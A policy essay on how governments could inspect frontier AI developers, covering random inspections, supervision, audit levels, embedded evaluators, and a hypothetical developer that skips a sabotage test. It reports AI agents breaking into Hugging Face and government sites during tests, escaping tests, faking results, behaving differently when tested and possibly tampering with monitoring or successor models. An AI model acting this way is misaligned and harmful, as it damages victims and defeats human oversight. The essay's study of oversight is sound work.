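A rule allowing inspections on suspicion might also have worked, depending on how broad the inspections could be. The Hugging Face breach gave officials ample grounds to inspect OpenAI. But American courts have sometimes limited inspections based on a complaint to the subject of that complaint. If officials had been limited to the Hugging Face breach in the same way, they might never have asked about Australia.

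A government learned of the Hugging Face incident within nine days, thanks to the victim, and inspectors could hardly have learned of it sooner after the event. Inspections might have been more useful beforehand. The monthly die roll would have had a 31% chance of triggering at least one inspection between late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw the agents' messages, and 11 July. If each inspection had a 50% chance of finding the problem, the chance of catching it in that period would have been 16%. A suspicion-triggered inspection would have required a tip from inside OpenAI, because nothing was visible from outside.

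Officials with on-demand access could have read the alert of 27 June two weeks before the breach. But OpenAI's responders read it and let the test continue. Inspection would have prevented the breach only if the officials had understood the alert better than the company's staff, or had been more willing to interrupt the test.

Anthropic's case looks the most favourable to random inspection, because the tests went on for months. Three monthly random draws from May to July would have given a 42% chance of at least one visit, and about a 23% chance of a visit that found something. An inspector could have picked some finished cybersecurity tests at random and checked whether the agents had stayed within bounds. This check would have required reading logs that Anthropic had either not read or not understood.

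### Incidents that nobody has found

The table includes only incidents that someone eventually discovered, so the longest delays are the most likely to be missing. If a developer finds in December that an agent broke into a company in April, the average delay will rise even though the developer's conduct has not changed.

The known cases are also a small and unrepresentative sample. Security staff at Hugging Face, a technology company, spotted the intrusion there, but the operator of an old statistics portal did not notice the one on its site. METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents. The experts on the EU's scientific panel worry that many incidents go unreported.

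The number of incidents a developer finds depends partly on how thoroughly it searches. In the week before the Australian hearing, according to Information Age, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records. Anthropic told the hearing it had found no incidents involving Australian government websites. Anthropic's agents may have behaved better there, or its search may have been less thorough, and the two statements aren't enough to tell which. A regulator that treated a higher count as proof of worse conduct would give developers a reason to stop searching.

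Random checks could help estimate how many incidents have been missed, but only if the sample is large or well targeted. Suppose inspectors read 1,000 randomly chosen agent runs and find no break-ins. They could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of runs involve one, which would allow for up to three million in a billion runs. They would learn far more by sampling from runs in which an agent had reached the internet, if they can identify those runs from the developer's logs.

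## How inspection of a frontier AI developer could be designed

The outside researchers who reviewed OpenAI's agents in August learned a lot in six days, but OpenAI decided what they could see and for how long. Several proposals would give outsiders more time or firmer rights. The proposals differ on whether inspectors should be officials or private experts, and on what should happen when an inspector finds a problem.

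### Supervision on the banking model

Wills wants officials to oversee frontier developers much as bank supervisors oversee banks. They would first review regular reports on each developer's activities, tests and safety measures. If something worried them, they could read internal documents, interview employees at any level and sit in on meetings. They would also have discretion over how to respond. A supervisor might start by passing on a safety practice that works at another developer, and could later delay a release, demand changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

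A supervisor who sat in on Arden's planning meetings in February might have heard that the sabotage test was falling behind schedule. The supervisor could then have asked Arden to run it before 2 March, without first proving that Arden had broken a rule. Wills concedes that under this approach a developer can't always tell in advance what officials will want.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve their aim, where the aim matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could work. The first condition is the hardest to show is met for frontier AI, because governments have barely tried the alternatives.

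Supervisors can visit each developer from time to time or assign a permanent team to it. Under the second arrangement, called dedicated continuous supervision, the same officials follow one developer all year. They learn whom to call and what its logs normally look like, so they should notice changes sooner. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working exclusively on each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. At that rate, supervising five frontier developers would take 75 to 100 people.

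### Private audits at four levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors check developers' safety claims using confidential information. It warns against judging a company by one product, a mistake it calls portfolio blindness. A developer uses many models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than any it sells, so an auditor can correctly report that the public chatbot is safe but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

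The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how far a reader can rely on an audit.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1, limited** | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, some documents, key staff | Undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| **2, moderate** | Months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
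| **3, high** | Years, several million dollars a year | All models and training data, any process or decision, continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| **4, very high** | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs everywhere, the chips themselves, premises and staff at short notice | Entirely new ways to cheat |

At level 1, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. If Arden asked for an audit of the model it plans to sell in September, the auditors would probably never hear about the skipped test. At level 2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, compare its written policies with what staff say happens, and check that the model they tested is the one in use. They would discover the skipped test at Arden if their sample included the internal model.

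Level 3 auditors may look at anything, and they review major decisions as the company makes them, so they could learn about the postponed test in the first week of March. Level 4 is for a company that tries to fool its auditors. Several teams that share no dependencies would make regular unannounced inspections and test samples of hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms control treaty.

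They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, though they thought both might be ready during 2027 if investment began soon. Audits that can catch most deliberate concealment may therefore not be available for some time.

Any audit also goes out of date, so the paper suggests a certificate that lapses when the company makes a material change. If Arden let its internal model start training runs, that would presumably count as a material change, but experts have not agreed on how large a change should require a new review.

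An audit at any of these levels still needs the developer's consent unless a law requires it. The developer also usually pays the auditor, an arrangement that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want someone else to pay at level 3 and urge research on alternatives for the lower levels. Other professions start to doubt an auditor's independence when one client supplies more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialist AI auditor might struggle to stay under that limit because there are so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues also call for a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, to check the auditors under standards that the government approves.

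### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outsiders often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late, because a model in internal use may already have tampered with its successor. A test of the finished model also reveals little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo Research has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has a stake in the idea. But the paper's main example, the attack on Hugging Face, is fair, because the agents responsible were taking a test during development.

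Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in an essay published on 12 September 2026. OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work.

The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, describes three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in the lowest tier, reviews a narrow topic and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier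 see more and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026), but banks don't choose their examiners or edit what they write.

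A separate METR study at Anthropic illustrates what such access can achieve. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

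METR also learned of three recent models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the last of them finished training in September or October. Evaluators with this much access can evidently find out about an internal model within weeks.

The public got much less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check.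 These concerns about publication would not stop an official with a duty of confidence from reading the evidence.

### A European team that could stop development

In October 2026 Hungary published an informal paper on regulating AI that proposed, among other things, a Frontier AI Safety Team of experts from across the EU. According to Bede (2026), Hungary's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, described the idea before a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. The experts could join in while a company was developing and testing a model, assess the risks, and slow or stop the work if they judged it dangerous. Tanács said that developers' voluntary promises were not enough.

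The proposal covers the period before a model reaches the market, when the EU's AI Act is weakest. The EU would probably have to amend the Act to create such a team, and European experts still couldn't inspect a laboratory in California without American consent. A team that can both investigate a model and halt it would also need a check on its judgment. One option is to let the experts make the finding and leave the order to the Commission. Arden would want to know what level of risk justifies a halt and how quickly a court could review one.

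### An inspection of Arden

Suppose a law lets an inspectorate inspect Arden, an AI developer, on demand and also requires random visits. A random draw on 1 April triggers a two-week visit by five inspectors. They arrive without notice and take a digital fingerprint of the company's logs. Then they ask for a list of every model Arden has trained or is using, and each model's permissions.

Arden could leave a model off the list, so the inspectors compare the list with the company's records of computing time. Suppose Arden's chips could supply 100 million hours in March, and the declared training runs, customer services and maintenance account for 92 million. The other 8 million hours might be idle time, poor bookkeeping or an undeclared training run. The inspectors ask which teams had access to the chips during those hours and read a sample of their job records. Brundage and colleagues warn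 that this kind of accounting is technically difficult, so a small gap alone is weak evidence of an undeclared run.

Once they have the list, the inspectors ask for the raw results of all four tests that Arden's policy requires for the internal model. They receive three, although the permission log shows that the model is already writing code.

The inspectors also examine other material, because the skipped test may not be Arden's only problem. They check the logs of internal use to see how much of the model's code a person reviewed and what happened to each alert. Alerts that staff dismissed deserve as much attention as confirmed incidents, since OpenAI's staff saw a warning on 27 June and let the test continue. To check security, the inspectors find out who can copy the model's weights and try to log in to a few former employees' accounts.

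The trigger and the notice can differ with the material.

| Material | What inspectors look for | Trigger that suits it | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test results** | Missing tests, results that a rerun can't reproduce | Random sample of finished reports | A few days, once the files are locked |
| **Training records** | Computing time that nobody can explain | Milestones, such as the end of a large run | A few days |
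| **Logs of internal use** | New permissions, unreviewed code, dismissed alerts | Random dates | None |
| **Security controls** | Old accounts, poorly protected copies of a model | Random dates | None |
| **Incident files** | Late reports, repeated causes | Suspicion, after a report or tip | None |

On-demand access is useful for all five kinds of material because it lets inspectors follow a lead from one to another. If they had a question about an old incident after reading the permission log, they could open the incident's file the same afternoon.

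The inspectors choose whom to interview. At Arden they would want to speak to the head of research, the engineer who should have run the sabotage test, someone who answers alerts at night and someone from security. In October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, according to NDTV. Privacy matters because an engineer is unlikely to criticise a decision in front of the person who made it. The inspectors could also pick some employees at random and ask everyone the same question, such as which planned tests did not happen, so that nobody stands out for having raised the subject.

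**Tests to rerun.** Inspectors can't rerun every test, so they should start with those Arden relied on when it decided to use or release a model, especially those the model only just passed, and add a few chosen at random. They should test the version in use, with and without its safeguards, on a system Arden can't monitor. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so at least some of the material should be new to Arden. The missing sabotage test takes three weeks, which is longer than the visit, so the team would have to run it remotely or watch Arden run it.

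### How many reports to check

Suppose Arden produces 200 test reports in a year and 10 of them are false. If inspectors check 20 at random, the chance that all 20 are honest is

C(190, 20) / C(200, 20) ≈ 0.34

where C(*n*, *i*) is again the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. They therefore have about a 66% chance of catching at least one false report. To reach 95%, they would have to check 51 reports, about a quarter of the total.

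The sample inspectors need hardly grows with the size of the company. If Arden produced 2,000 reports and 100 were false, checking 58 at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But random sampling is poor at finding a single false report. If only one of the 200 reports is false, a sample of 20 has a 10% chance of including it, and inspectors would need to check 190 for a 95% chance.

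These figures assume that inspectors recognise every false report they open. If they recognise only half, the chance that a sample of 20 catches at least one of the 10 false reports falls from 66% to about 40%. Rerunning the test would help more than rereading the report, though it costs more.

Inspectors are more likely to catch a false report if they check a larger share of the reports they have reason to distrust. Suppose they distrust 40 of the 200 reports, perhaps because the tests were rushed, and 8 of the 10 false ones are among those 40. Checking 10 of the 40 and 10 of the other 160 raises their chance of catching at least one false report to about 93%. The checks on the other 160 also help if the inspectors distrusted the wrong reports.

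The same arithmetic applies to interviews. About thirty people at Arden know that the company skipped the sabotage test. If they are among 600 technical staff and inspectors interview 20 at random, the chance of interviewing at least one who knows is about 65%, though whether that person tells them about it depends on how safe they feel.

### Where suspicion comes from

Employees are the best source of information that was never logged. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, and rewards for those who reveal violations such as undeclared computing power. The reward would have to be large enough to persuade an engineer who expects to lose a well-paid career, but a large reward might tempt someone to delay reporting a breach until it would earn more, so it would make sense to pay more for early reports.

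Random visits can also protect informants. If inspectors came only when they suspected something, their arrival in July would show Arden's managers that one of about thirty people had talked. If inspectors also came at random and routinely asked for every test result, the managers could not be sure that anyone had talked.

Customers and companies that build on a developer's models can report weak safeguards in the products they use, but they rarely see internal models. Developers' own incident reports can cover internal models, but they include only what the developer has noticed and chosen to disclose. Officials can get more from these reports by comparing them with reports from victims. When a company like Hugging Face reports an intrusion by unknown AI agents, officials could, within a day, ask every frontier developer whether the agents were theirs. If a developer says no and later turns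 out to be responsible, it either searched badly or misled officials, and either would justify an inspection.

An inspectorate can match its response to the strength of the evidence. A vague complaint might lead to a written question with a deadline of a few days, while a letter that names a particular test would lead to a visit. Missing records and unusually clean ones are also worth following up. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should count an unjustified refusal of access against the developer, as financial auditors do.

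### Capture and political pressure

Regulatory capture is more likely when inspectors spend years with one developer or hope to work there. Rotating staff, mixed teams and waiting periods before inspectors change employer reduce this risk. A random draw leaves less room for favouritism than an official's discretion, so capture is a stronger objection to supervision than to a fixed programme of random visits.

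Pressure can also come from an inspectorate's own government. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the US Commerce Department, assesses new AI models. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

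AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* adds that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. In April one director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next resigned after a few months. Critics fear that the White House could change or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The AP does not describe any finding that officials altered, but the public cannot check for such changes if the centre does not publish its findings.

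A legislature can make such interference harder by fixing a minimum number of inspections in law, requiring the random draw to be held in public, funding the work through a levy on developers and setting a deadline for the inspectorate to publish a summary of its findings. These protections have limits, since the House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB even though it has a levy and a legal mandate.

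### Too few experts

AP puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If a level 3 audit cost $5 million a year for each developer, auditing five would cost $25 million a year, two and a half times the centre's budget. That is a small sum for a national government, but finding staff is harder because developers pay far more than the state.

Wills hopes that public service and the chance to make real decisions will attract some specialists. A government can also keep the legal powers with its officials and hire outside specialists to run the tests. Many of these specialists own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar them from leading an audit of a company they have a stake in, but would let people who recently left a developer do narrow technical work if they disclose their ties.

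More staff will not settle what makes a good test. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the AP that there was no standard way to check how safely an AI agent acts, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. An inspector who checks only that the booking is correct could miss a serious mistake the agent made while making it.

### Secrets that inspectors could lose

An inspectorate that held copies of several developers' models and security plans would be an attractive target for spies. The simplest answer is to hold as little of this material as possible. METR's staff work at Anthropic on its computers, and government inspectors could do the same. Brundage and colleagues also suggest dividing sensitive material so no auditor sees all of it. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small systems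 not in production use.

If inspectors work on a company's computers, the company may be able to see which files they open. The KPMG case showed that a firm can exploit advance knowledge of an inspector's interests. The law could have an outside body hold the logs of inspectors' file access and release them only after a suspected leak.

Some risk of leaks would remain, but a handful of vetted inspectors would probably add little to the risk from a developer's own staff and networks. At least two developers have already had AI research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

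### The burden on developers

A $1 million level 2 audit would cost Arden about 0.0025% of its annual revenue. It would cost a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue 2%, and the work would take up a much larger share of its engineers' time. Fixed costs like these can protect big companies from new competitors.

Most proposals deal with this by exempting smaller firms. A spending threshold, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, exempts nearly every developer except the biggest spenders. But a developer that stays below the threshold might still match last year's most dangerous model. Wills has the opposite worry, that supervisors will gradually cover more firms and less serious risks. A legislature could address both concerns by letting the regulator add a company below the threshold, but only through a published decision that the company can challenge.

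Inspectors can also cut the burden by coordinating. If American, British and European officials all want to check Arden's security in the same month, they could make one visit and share the results.

### Findings that nobody has to act on

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. After METR's larger study came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

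In response to the study, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to its policy. The company therefore still decides whether it has crossed a limit it set for itself. METR can disagree publicly but can't compel Anthropic to act.

Publishing a finding still has some value, because lawmakers, customers and rival researchers can respond to it. A legislature that wanted more could attach consequences to findings in advance. For example, Arden might have 30 days to produce the result of its fourth test. If it missed the deadline, it would have to stop using its internal model to write code until it complied. The regulator, not Arden, would decide whether the result was good enough. Arden should have a quick way to appeal, because inspectors make mistakes and stopping an important model is expensive.

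A power to act also needs people willing to use it. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had plenty of authority but were slow to act.

### The case for self-policing

The best argument for leaving inspection to the companies is speed. METR's team was at work inside Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's essay, while the first assessments under the FRONTIER Act might not begin before mid-2028. The access is also deep, since METR can talk to Anthropic's staff, which the EU's rules on models don't let the Commission do. If the arrangement works badly, the two sides can change it in a week without new legislation.

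President Trump has taken this approach. In September, he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing." Six of them signed an accord that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The AP points out that his administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep their promises, and that they can limit what evaluators see or stop using them.

Self-policing also depends on developers volunteering. A developer with something to hide has the least reason to invite METR in, and one that falls behind its rivals may decide it no longer has time for an evaluation. Even a willing developer chooses its evaluators, who know they might not be invited back if they write a harsh report.

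But a government could combine embedded evaluators with a right to inspect. It could let companies keep the evaluators they have, require those evaluators to send it their unredacted reports, and recheck a random sample of their work. Anthropic could then keep its methods secret from competitors while officials read the evidence behind METR's estimate.
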